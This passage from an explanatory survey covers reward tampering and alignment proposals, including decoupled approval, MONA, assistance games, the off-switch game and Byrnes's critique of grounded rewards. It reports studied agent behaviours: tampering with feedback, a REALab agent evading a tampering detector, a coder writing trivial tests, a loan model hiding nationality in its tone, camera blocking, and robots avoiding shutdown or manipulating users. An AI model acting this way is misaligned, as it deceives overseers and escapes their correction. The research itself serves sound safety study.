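In the grid, the safe policy stays in the left half, where it can meet only the expert, so the fool's opinion does not count, however often the agent visits the fool. This process is uninfluenceable in Armstrong's sense. However, someone has to supply a policy known to be safe, and the agent has to predict accurately what people would have said in situations that never arose. Assistance games use another uninfluenceable design, which treats feedback as evidence about a true reward that the agent cannot change.

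### Asking about an action the agent did not take

These planning methods need an agent with an explicit model of its world. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that works with ordinary deep reinforcement learning. A person gives approval, a judgement of how good an action is, taking its consequences into account. The algorithm credits each action only with its own approval, as TAMER does. The new step is to draw two actions independently from the agent's policy, carry out one and ask for feedback on the other.

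Suppose the soda-can robot can collect a can, which deserves an approval of 1, or pay the office worker a compliment, which deserves 0. A compliment puts her in a good mood and adds 2 to whatever mark she gives next. If she marks the action the robot has just taken, collecting earns 1 and the compliment earns 2, so training favours compliments. With decoupling there are four cases:

| What the robot does | What it asks about | Mark |
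|---|---|---|
| Collects a can | Collecting | 1 |
| Collects a can | Complimenting | 0 |
| Compliments her | Collecting | 3 |
| Compliments her | Complimenting | 2 |

If the robot chooses each action half the time, questions about collecting get an average mark of 2, and questions about complimenting get 1. This gap of 1 is the correct difference between the two actions. Compliments still raise her marks, but equally for both answers.

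The general proof takes one line. Let k be the action the agent asks about, δ the honest approval for it, and c the amount that the action actually taken adds to the mark. The average update to the policy is then

average of (δ + c) × ∇ log π(k | s) = average of δ × ∇ log π(k | s) + (average of c) × (average of ∇ log π(k | s))

The last average is always zero, because making one action more likely makes the others less likely by the same total amount, so the tampering term disappears. Separating c from the rest is valid only because the agent draws its two actions independently.

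The proof also requires c to be the same for every question. A good mood may meet this condition, but an argument usually doesn't. If the robot persuades the office worker that compliments are good for morale, it raises her mark for complimenting but not her mark for collecting. If the rise is 2 and the robot compliments with probability p, questions about complimenting get an average mark of 2p, against 1 for collecting. Training then favours compliments once p is above one half. If the rise is 10, it favours them once p is above one in ten. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing. They suspect that decoupling can still work while these actions are rare, but they have not proved it.

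They tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world where the distance between two blocks represents the feedback, so the agent can change its feedback by moving the blocks. Its task is to collect small apples worth 1 each, open a door and take a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. Where a table cell has two figures, the first is from a policy-gradient method and the second is from Q-learning.

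| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18%, 26% | 13.4, 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval | 6%, 12% | 13.7, 11.9 |
| Ordinary learning from feedback that blocks cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% is probably the rate at which agents knock into them by accident. Most of the reduction in tampering came from crediting each action only with its own approval. Agents trained this way tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but did not go looking for them. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering.

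The tampering detector caught every episode with tampering when the agent had not trained against it. An agent that did train against it learned to spin between the two blocks and move each one a little at a time. This agent tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes.

In the experiment, a neural network trained on the true rewards gave the approval instead of a person, and most agents needed about 100 million steps. A human rater would also have a harder job than usual, because she would have to judge an action the agent never took and imagine what it would have led to.

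### Approval without hindsight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, also combine myopic training with approval, but they address influence that takes several steps. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An ordinary agent learns to maximise its return, but a MONA agent learns to maximise

reward now + approval now

In MONA, the approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. TAMER's teachers may also think ahead, but MONA adds the rule that the overseer must not wait to see what the action leads to. She can base her forecast on her own judgement, a reward model, a committee or a research project.

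Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram of the two kinds of training to prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the state in which it is judged and the reward and approval for its current action. A MONA agent that follows the office worker around for five steps must therefore get approval at each step. It can still gain by convincing her that its current action will turn out well.

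MONA was tested on three tasks in which cheating takes at least two steps. In each task, the MONA agent and the ordinary agent received the same feedback and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

In the programming task, a language model wrote ten tests for a problem and then a program to pass them. Another model marked the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score depended mainly on how many of the model's own tests it passed. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating consistently. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, each time with a list that was already in order, and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent earned less reward in training but did better on high-quality tests it had not seen. The researchers had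 instructed both agents to act as bad programmers at the start, because the underlying model was already too good at such problems to improve. They acknowledge this may have affected what the agents learned.

In the loan task, the model summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. Farquhar and colleagues generated the applications so that the rewarded decision always matched nationality, but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was

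0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4

The ordinary agent scored above this limit without triggering the monitor. It described the same finances in a more negative tone when the applicant was English, then used the tone to make its decision. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its score.

The monitor probably did little to keep nationality out of the summaries. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, which rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone. They think the model was reluctant to mention nationality before training.

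The third task was a small grid in which an agent earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. Each step reduced the reward by 0.01 and an episode lasted at most 50 steps, so the reward for a second box always exceeded the penalty for the extra steps. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not. A MONA agent that started with the camera-blocking policy unlearned it.

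The results support the theory, but the approvers were programs and language models, and the language tasks had only two steps. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, for example, an agent could write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than an overseer can judge accurately. A capable agent may then need very short steps, which would give the overseer many more to approve.

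### Helping the rater judge

Deception within one step increases the expected reward only if the rater misses it often enough. Suppose that honest work gets an average reward of 0.6, while a deceptive report gets 1 if she believes it and 0 if she doesn't. Deception then gets a higher average reward if she catches it less than 40% of the time. If the task is so hard that honest work gets only 0.1, that threshold rises to 90%. Better judgement by the rater therefore removes some of the gain from deception that remains under myopic training.

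Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling for this purpose in 2018. The user trains a simple helper on a job she can judge alone, such as counting cans in photographs. With its help, she judges a harder job, perhaps a week of the robot's work, and trains an agent on those judgements. That agent can then help her judge something harder still. Everitt and colleagues expect this to help her train the reward model better and to make it harder for an agent to take control from her.

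But each helper also learns from human feedback, so it may have learned to please her. An error in the can counter affects every later judgement that relies on it. The method works only if each job is easy enough to judge with the helpers she already has.

Farquhar's programming task is a small experiment in assisted judgement, because the agent writes tests that help the overseer grade its program. The tests became useless when the agent got credit for the program's grade as well as for the tests, but they remained useful when it got credit only for their quality. This suggests that a helper should not share in the reward for work it helps to judge.

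Another way to help raters is to show them an action's consequences. Liang and colleagues suggested this in 2025 as a remedy for sycophancy. Raters would see simulated consequences before judging an answer, so that pleasant but false answers would lose their appeal. Farquhar and colleagues tested a related idea in the loan task. They gave each summary to a separate, frozen model, which made the decision, and they used the result as approval for the summary. The cheating returned even though training was still myopic. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen model towards the rewarded decision.

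So seeing consequences may expose a false answer, but it also gives the agent credit for whatever produces good-looking consequences. Expert forecasters could cause the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who bases her approval on a prediction market. The traders notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high score. They have no reason to mention that the score comes from cheating, so the overseer approves the summary.

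These experiments used language models as judges, so they do not measure how much help improves a person's judgement. But they show that the same help can be useful or harmful depending on what the helper gets credit for.

### What the agent loses

In a 2016 game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a brilliant move, "Move 37", that baffled top players and at first looked like a blunder. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have rejected it, and Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA.

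A MONA agent can still do better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval accurately forecasts what would happen under an expert's policy, the agent performs at least as well as the expert. For example, an overseer might habitually keep searching for cans when the battery is low. Recharging once is worth more than searching, even if she returns to her habit afterwards. If her forecasts are accurate, the robot therefore learns to recharge, which improves on her habit by one step. If she accurately forecast what would happen under the best possible policy, the robot would learn that policy.

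The agent cannot learn a plan whose early steps look pointless to her. How much it loses depends on how she arrives at her approval. Farquhar and colleagues list several methods, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer decides | Plans the agent can learn |
|---|---|
| She asks whether the step would help her finish the task herself | Those she could carry out |
| She predicts how useful the step will be to the agent | Those she can see the point of |
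| She consults a stronger predictor | Those the predictor understands, including successful cheating |
| She watches a simulation of the agent continuing | Those that score well in the simulation |
| She waits for the real outcome | Everything ordinary reinforcement learning can find |

In Go this caution would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly. With human-supplied reward, a surprising plan with a high score may be brilliant, or it may have fooled the rater. Suppose that a familiar plan is worth 10. An unfamiliar one looks better, but it is truly worth 15 with probability q and −20 otherwise. Ordinary training picks the unfamiliar plan and MONA the familiar one. The unfamiliar plan is the better choice on average only if

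15q − 20(1 − q) > 10

which requires q to be above about 86%. If the worst case were a loss of 1 instead of 20, about 69% would be enough.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because the possible harm was limited and developers could still detect and correct most cheating. They recommended improving monitoring first and using MONA only where even a few hidden failures would be unacceptable. They expected this to change as agents became more capable, because bad plans would do more harm and people would find it harder to tell them from brilliant ones.

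## What changes if human feedback is treated as evidence about reward?

A MONA agent gets credit for less of its influence than an ordinary agent does, but it still maximises the numbers that people give it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposes that an agent should instead treat those numbers as evidence about the reward. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that ordinary reinforcement learning could not align a robot's values just by having a person supply the signal, because of the objections from accuracy and position.

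In Russell's view, an environment can never supply actual reward, only information about it. When the office worker presses a thumbs-up button, her action is evidence about what she wants. The robot's goal is the true reward, which it never observes. In slides for a 2017 talk, *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell adds that an agent has nothing to gain by seizing the button, because "hijacking the mechanism loses information". His book *Human Compatible* (2019) makes the same distinction between reward signals and actual reward.

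### What a forced thumbs-up is worth

Suppose the soda-can robot has tried a new way of stacking cans and thinks the result is equally likely to be good or bad. The office worker approves of 90% of good outcomes and 20% of bad ones. If she approves, Bayes' rule gives

P(good | approval) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.82

If she disapproves, the probability falls to about 0.11. But if the robot presses the button itself, or forces her to press it, approval is certain whether the outcome is good or bad:

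P(good | forced approval) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.5

The robot has learned nothing, so it earns less on average from later uses of the new method. Suppose each later use is worth 1 if the method is good and −1 if it is bad. A robot that continues only if she honestly approves earns an average of 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35 per use. A robot that forces her approval earns an average of 0, whether it continues or stops.

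The same calculation handles inaccurate ratings. If she gives a step 7 out of 10, the robot needs only the rates at which she gives a 7 after good and bad outcomes, and it doesn't have to assume that the step deserves 7 units of reward. Each approval multiplies the odds that the outcome is good by 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, so two independent approvals raise the probability to 95%. If she approved both times because she couldn't see behind a door, her errors are not independent and the robot will overestimate this probability.

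The robot also needs to know how its own behavior affects her approval. Suppose that after the robot compliments her, she approves of 95% of good outcomes and 85% of bad ones. Her approval should then raise the probability that the outcome was good to only 0.53. If the robot still uses 90% and 20%, it will calculate a probability of 0.82.

### Value reinforcement learning

Everitt and Hutter (2016) built this idea into a formal agent in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. Wireheading is their term for reward tampering. They found that treating the signal as evidence does not by itself remove the incentive to tamper with it.

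The agent has two sets of beliefs. B predicts which reward r the agent will observe in each state s, including states in which it has tampered with the signal. C gives the probability that each possible utility function u is the true one. The agent updates C as if the observed reward were genuine.

In Everitt and Hutter's example, a chess agent is unsure whether its designers want it to win or lose. It assigns probability 2/3 to losing being worth −1 and 1/3 to losing being worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 in either case. The agent can lose and set its sensor to report +1. Under C, a reward of +1 after a loss proves that losing is good, so the agent gives this plan a value of 1 and loses on purpose. Everitt and Hutter show that such an agent always values a plan the same as an ordinary reinforcement learning agent would.

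They therefore allow only actions for which B and C agree. For every state an action might lead to, and every reward r, it must be true that

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

This rules out the fake reward, because B predicts it with certainty and C gives it a probability of only 1/3. For the remaining actions, the agent's average belief after seeing the reward equals its belief beforehand:

Σ B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) = Σ C(r | s) × C(u) × C(r | s, u) / C(r | s) = C(u)

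The sums are over all possible rewards. Losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. It can still learn from the rewards it observes, but it can't choose actions to push its beliefs in a convenient direction. This is closely related to Armstrong's requirement that a learning process be unriggable.

In a toy experiment with 20 states, an ordinary agent always chose a state where a false signal gave it the maximum reward of 3. In most settings, the constraint limited the other agent to states with a genuine signal. The theory covers a single action followed by a single reward, and it doesn't prevent accidental tampering or tampering by someone else. The designer also has to make B and C agree wherever the signal is genuine, which in the experiment required two states known to be free of tampering.

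An agent with a correct model of how its actions distort the reward signal could pursue the undistorted reward directly. Everitt and Hutter think this would probably solve the problem, but they expect such a model to be too hard to specify in most cases. Russell argues that an agent loses information by tampering with the signal, but his argument assumes the agent has such a model.

### Assistance games

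In value reinforcement learning, the person's only role is to emit rewards. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a paper Russell co-wrote, gave her actions of her own. They model value alignment as a game between a person and a robot, now usually called an assistance game:

1. A fixed parameter θ determines the true reward for every state and every pair of actions. The person knows θ, and the robot starts with a probability for each possible value.
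2. At each step, both players observe the state and choose an action, and each sees what the other did.
3. Both players are scored by the true reward, but the robot never observes it.

Russell answers the objection from accuracy by saying that the person only has to act as if she knew the reward function. Similarly, people can tell the sounds of "cat" and "cut" apart without being able to write down the rule. He answers the objection from position by making the person a player in the game whose actions depend on θ. Pressing the thumbs-up button is one of those actions, so the robot gets no reward for the press itself.

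The person also has a reason to teach the robot. In one of Hadfield-Menell's examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes more. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ. The robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips, and the robot starts out considering every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

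| What the person makes | What the robot infers | What the robot makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips, the best choice on her own | θ is above 0.5, and 0.75 on average | 90 paperclips | 1.04 + 46.8 = 47.84 |
| One of each | θ is about 0.5 | 50 of each | 1 + 50 = 51 |

She gains more than 3 overall by giving up 0.04 on her own work. Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard method of inferring a reward from behaviour, assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them. An assistance game assumes that they will communicate, which fits Ho's virtual-dog trainers much better.

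### The off-switch game

An assistance game can also give a robot a reason to let people stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot considers an action with an unknown utility U to a person. It can act immediately, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she can switch it off or let it continue. A rational person allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting has an expected utility of

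E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is therefore never worse than the better of the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The argument fails if the robot models the person's decision as a random event, such as lightning striking the switch, because the decision then provides no evidence about U.

Suppose the robot could reorganise the office kitchen, which would be worth 10 if people like the result and −20 if they don't. The last column of the table shows how often the person can decide wrongly before the robot does better by acting immediately than by waiting for the person's decision.

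| Robot's confidence that people will like it | Utility of acting now | Utility of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that has learned enough about the reward has little reason to keep asking people before it acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this, noting that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to let a toddler travelling alone switch it off. Little is lost if the robot's confidence is justified. But people mainly need an off switch for when a robot is wrong, which it can be even when it is 99% sure.

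Designers can't solve this by making the robot permanently unsure. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, too much uncertainty made the robot less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. Their proof also assumes that the person's decision is the only source of information about U. If there were others, the robot might disable its switch, learn about U from them and then decide for itself.

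Later analyses relax some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and calls the bell-shaped beliefs and logistic errors assumed in parts of the original unrealistic. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models people with limited rationality and again finds that a machine leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

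### Written rewards as evidence

The same reasoning applies when a programmer writes the reward function. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written function as an observation about what the designer wants. They assume that she chose it because it led to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return in that environment from following the written reward)

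The constant β says how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

Suppose a designer gives the soda-can robot −1 for a rescue instead of −3, but has only tested it in a small office where its battery never runs low. Both numbers lead to the same behaviour there, so her choice isn't evidence of how bad a rescue is. When the robot moves to a larger building, it should treat the right penalty for a rescue as unknown. If it took −1 literally, it would start searching on a low battery.

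Representing uncertainty about reward helps the robot only if it also plans cautiously. Suppose a shortcut across an unfamiliar surface saves 3 points, and the robot assigns equal probability to the surface being worth −10, 0 or +10. The average gain is 3, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot evaluate the shortcut using the worst plausible reward, which makes it worth −7.

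Inverse Reward Design tested this on grid maps where the designer had planned for dirt, grass and a target, but 5% of the test map was lava. The robot learned to avoid the lava even when it had no label for it. The method also helped when two sensors that had always agreed began to disagree, since the robot went to a target that both recognised. Both approaches did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that could mistake lava for a target.

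No human designers took part in the experiments. A cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that would be good, and the method can't recover a true reward that is missing from its list of possibilities. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) reduces the designer's work by letting her write a separate reward for each of several environments and treating all of these rewards as evidence about the true one.

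### When the robot's model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can remove a robot's reason to obey a shutdown command. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a sign error and calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

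The faulty robot always takes the risky action. In 5% of all cases the true result is −50, which contributes −2.5 to the average result. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the person can't give any orders that make the robot worth having. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the robot treats the command only as evidence about θ, and the risky action looks better than stopping for both values of θ.

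Programmers could make the robot obey the shutdown command automatically. In Carey's example, the person can then order the safe action and shut down any robot that starts on the risky one. This strategy earns 0.9 on average if the robot can't avoid the situation in which it can be stopped, but a robot that can avoid that situation will do so. If programmers instead give the robot a large reward for shutting down, correctly programmed robots shut down too. If the reward exactly compensates the robot for stopping, the robot will still avoid the button for even a slight gain, such as reusing the button's parts.

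A defender of assistance games can reply that the robot should have allowed for a sign error. Suppose it assigns the error a 10% probability and estimates that the person gives a wrong order one time in 200. A shutdown command would then raise the probability of the disastrous outcome from 5% to about 91%, and the robot would stop. Carey answers that designers would have to anticipate every error that might matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is computationally intractable. He would rather rely on a small module that people can check thoroughly than on an entire model of human values being correct.

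The robot can also misunderstand how a person communicates. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a game in which a person and a robot look for the best of several options. They can achieve the best possible result if she uses her choices purely as a code for what she has learned, but the result can be arbitrarily bad if the robot decodes them differently. A similar problem arose when Thomaz and Breazeal's teachers used the reward button to suggest the robot's next action, while the algorithm expected feedback on the previous one.

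Even an honest, rational person may be unable to correct a robot that interprets her literally. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a robot that helps someone build one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, shape A requires a block at the side, while for shape B she can put the next block at the side or on top. Suppose she wants A and the robot gives A a probability of 0.3. If she puts a block at the side, the robot reasons that someone building B would do this half the time:

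P(A | side) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × ½) ≈ 0.46

The robot still assigns B a higher probability, so it finishes the wrong shape. She can't stop it, because a block on top would be even stronger evidence for B. Lazarski and Fisac's robot instead assumes that she chooses blocks partly to inform it. Someone who wanted B would put the block on top because that is clearer evidence for B, so the robot infers A from a block at the side.

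They prove that this solves the problem in one step for a restricted class of games. They also argue that such a robot responds better to correction whether or not its model of the person is accurate. Other researchers worry that the robot would be more sensitive to mistaken assumptions, because the person may not be trying to teach.

Russell agrees that robots will need much better models of human thinking, noting that someone who loses a chess game usually wasn't trying to lose. He hopes robots can learn from the vast amount of written and filmed material about what people do and how others react. But more data won't correct a model that consistently misinterprets it.

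### When the person's values change

An assistance game fixes θ from the start. But people's preferences change, and a robot may be able to change them. Russell's solution is to require the robot to maximise the person's original reward function, so that it gains nothing by making her preferences easier to satisfy.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, another paper Russell co-wrote, show what can go wrong with objectives of this kind. They extend the MDP so that an action can change both the state and the person's reward function. In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Before he believes them he rates this −100, and afterwards he rates it +100. Doing nothing is worth 0 to him before he believes them. Showing him the theories for H steps therefore gives a total of

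−100 + 100 × (H − 1)

This is positive for any H above 2. The table shows how the system's behaviour depends on whose ratings count.

| Whose ratings count | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Makes him a conspiracy theorist if it has more than two steps |
| Bob's at the end | Makes him a conspiracy theorist even if it has only one step |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone if he starts as a non-believer, but keeps him a believer if he starts as one |
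| Every possible Bob's, each of whom must find the result no worse than having no system | Nothing |

Using Bob's initial ratings can lock in views he would otherwise have outgrown. If he later changed his mind by chance, the system would try to change it back. Using his initial ratings can also give the system a reason to change him. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet but he would hate the life. A system that serves his original ambition encourages him to become a poet and keeps him one, although he rates every step −10 once he is a poet.

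"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight objectives and finds that each one either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. The paper doesn't conclude that the problem is hopeless, since people help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of which wishes should count when someone changes. But Russell's requirement doesn't settle which version of a person a robot should serve. Teachers and therapists are supposed to change people, and a robot in either job would need some way to tell that kind of change from manipulation.

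### How far researchers have built it

Solving an assistance game exactly is difficult because the robot has to plan for everything it might learn about θ. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the fact that the person already knows θ to reduce the computation by an exponential factor. This let them solve larger problems and drop the assumption that the person is perfectly rational. In the solutions, the simulated person taught and the robot interpreted the person's actions as teaching. Lazarski and Fisac still consider the general method too slow for a robot to use in real time.

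The most ambitious system so far is probably AssistanceZero, which Laidlaw and colleagues presented in 2025. It helps a person build structures in the video game Minecraft without being told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals she has in mind. It extends AlphaZero with a neural network that predicts the person's actions and the rewards, so it can plan while unsure of the goal. It did better than assistants trained by imitation or by reinforcement learning without planning. In a study with human players, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building.

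These results show that an assistant can be useful while uncertain which of an enormous number of goals a player has. But a Minecraft building is an unusually convenient goal, because it stays the same during the task and anyone can check it block by block. The experiment doesn't show whether the method would prevent the assistant from flattering the player, or what the assistant would do if it could change what the player wanted to build.

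### What the feedback is evidence about

All these designs need a definition of the true reward. Russell says the machine should realise human values, but the mathematics works equally well if θ represents a person's approval, her considered preferences, her welfare or the reward signal in her brain.

Suppose the office worker is trying to give up sugar. The robot brings her a soda, and she presses the thumbs-up button. The table uses invented figures to show how much the same press might reveal about each of these things, given an even prior.

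| What "good" means | Chance of a press if good | Chance of a press if bad | Probability of "good" after a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| She approves at that moment | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Her brain registers a reward | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| She would choose the soda on reflection | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| The soda is good for her health | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

A person's momentary approval is the easiest of these to learn from a button. But if the true reward is her approval or the signal in her brain, a robot can achieve its goal by flattering or drugging her. When button presses are treated only as evidence about reward, the robot gains nothing by pressing the button itself, but it can still gain by manipulating her.

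Russell's argument works better for considered preferences and health, because flattery doesn't make the soda a better choice or a healthier drink. But the button provides much less evidence about them. In this example it provides none about her health, so the robot would need another source, such as a blood test.

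## Can a little human feedback steer rewards measured in the world?

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes taking an agent's reward from measurements in the world, with a small amount of human feedback to adjust which measurements count. For example, if someone presses the thumbs-up button every time the robot brings her a soda, a blood test could show whether the soda is harming her. David Silver worked on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the textbook with the soda-can robot. Both have since founded companies to build agents that learn from their own experience (The Decoder, *Google DeepMind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*; Sequoia Capital, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*).

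### Judging results instead of actions

Silver and Sutton object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an agent's action without seeing what it leads to. The agent then learns to do what the expert expects to work. Suppose the expert thinks the long way round the office is a waste of time and gives it 2 out of 10. The robot will never learn that the long route passes a meeting room full of cans. Silver and Sutton call this limit an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance.

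Their alternative is a grounded reward, a signal from the environment after the agent has acted. A health assistant could use resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor could use exam results. People can supply grounded rewards too. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, while an expert who has only read the recipe has to guess.

So the ceiling depends on when people judge, and much human feedback avoids it because people judge after the agent has acted. Christiano's raters watched clips of the simulated robot's behavior, and they could reward a backflip without knowing how to produce one.

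### The two levels

A general assistant needs a different reward for each goal. In Silver and Sutton's sketch, a neural network computes the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. If the user asks for help getting fitter, the network might combine her heart rate, sleep and step count. Her later feedback, such as how satisfied she is, adjusts the network.

In the simplest version, the network is just a set of weights w:

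- At the lower level, the agent looks for the policy that maximises the total of w₁ × signal₁ + w₂ × signal₂ + …
- At the upper level, the system looks for the weights whose resulting policy satisfies the user most.

Suppose a fitness assistant earns this reward each day:

w × steps in thousands + (1 − w) × hours of sleep

A balanced plan gives the user 8,000 steps and 8 hours of sleep, which is worth 8 at any w. A punishing plan gives her 14,000 steps and 5 hours of sleep, which is worth 5 + 9w. With w at one half, the assistant chooses the punishing plan because it earns 9.5. After she complains once that she is exhausted, the system lowers w below one third, and the assistant chooses the balanced plan every day from then on.

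This answers part of the objection from accuracy, because the user never has to say how much reward Tuesday's walk deserves. But the system still has to find the right signals and weights. Most people care about their resting heart rate because of what it suggests about their health, and a learner may want good exam results only as a sign that she can speak Spanish. An agent that maximises these signals treats means as ends, the mistake that Marklund and colleagues found in rewards learned from choices. The user can correct the agent only once she notices the mistake, which may take years if the harm is slow.

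The objection from position still applies at both levels, because the step counter, the Spanish examiner and the user are all part of the world the agent acts in. Silver and Sutton note that one could treat the user's feedback as the agent's single overall reward, and the measured signals as a means to it. The agent would then have a direct incentive to influence what the user reports, much as user ratings probably encouraged flattery in GPT-4o.

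If the agent instead maximises only the current mix of signals, her satisfaction matters to it only because her feedback can change the mix. According to Everitt and colleagues' analysis, an agent that plans with its current reward function and foresees such a change will try to prevent it.

Silver and Sutton see the adjustable reward as a safety benefit. If an agent began turning the Earth's resources into paperclips, the system could respond to signs of human concern by changing the reward before the agent went too far. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set each other, and say it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. They also accept that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

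### Byrnes's critique

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that future AI will probably learn this way but thinks the plan for steering it will fail. His argument has five main premises:

1. A sufficiently capable agent will find whatever earns high reward, including things its designers never considered.
2. Every reward function available in the plan gives high reward to something harmful.
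3. Using human feedback to choose among these functions therefore only replaces one harmful incentive with another.
4. Developers can fix a bad incentive today by switching the agent off and editing its reward, but a capable enough agent will anticipate this and plan around it.
5. Nothing else in the training gives the agent a reason to care about people.

He concludes that such an agent would cooperate only while cooperation served its own goals.

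To support the second premise, Byrnes suggests that the fitness assistant could strap the user's step counter to a paint shaker or drug her to make her sleep. A Spanish tutor could bribe the examiner. The table adds the first two ideas to the fitness example, with invented instrument readings.

| Plan | Steps recorded | Hours of sleep recorded | Reward at w = 0.5 | Reward at w = 0.2 | Reward at w = 0 |
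|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 8,000 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Punishing | 14,000 | 5 | 9.5 | 6.8 | 5 |
| Step counter on a paint shaker | 60,000 | 8 | 34 | 18.4 | 8 |
| Sedating the user | 0 | 16 | 8 | 12.8 | 16 |

No value of w makes the balanced plan the best. The assistant uses the paint shaker if w is above about 0.12 and sedates her if it is below. Byrnes calls a hypothetical system with a hundred adjustable weights a "100-dimensional snake pit".

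Silver and Sutton's neural network could do more than adjust one weight. For example, it might learn to ignore a step counter that nobody is wearing. Byrnes replies that a more elaborate reward function changes how the agent cheats but doesn't stop it from cheating. He gives examples and challenges others to write a reward function he cannot break, but this does not prove that no such function exists. An assistant that can only send messages also has far fewer ways to cheat than one that controls a robot.

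The premise about caring is stronger when reward accounts for more of the agent's behaviour. Byrnes thinks most people are kind partly because of innate social drives, and that language models pick up some human tendencies by imitating human writing. An agent that learned almost everything from reward would have neither source of kindness, but one that started as a language model might keep some of those tendencies.

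### Replies to the critique

In the discussion below Byrnes's essay, one commenter argues that agents may never become dangerously capable unless researchers first stop them from gaming their rewards. Progress would stall, for example, if a million AI researchers wrote papers that looked good but didn't work. The commenter suggests that solving reward gaming might also provide the tools for alignment.

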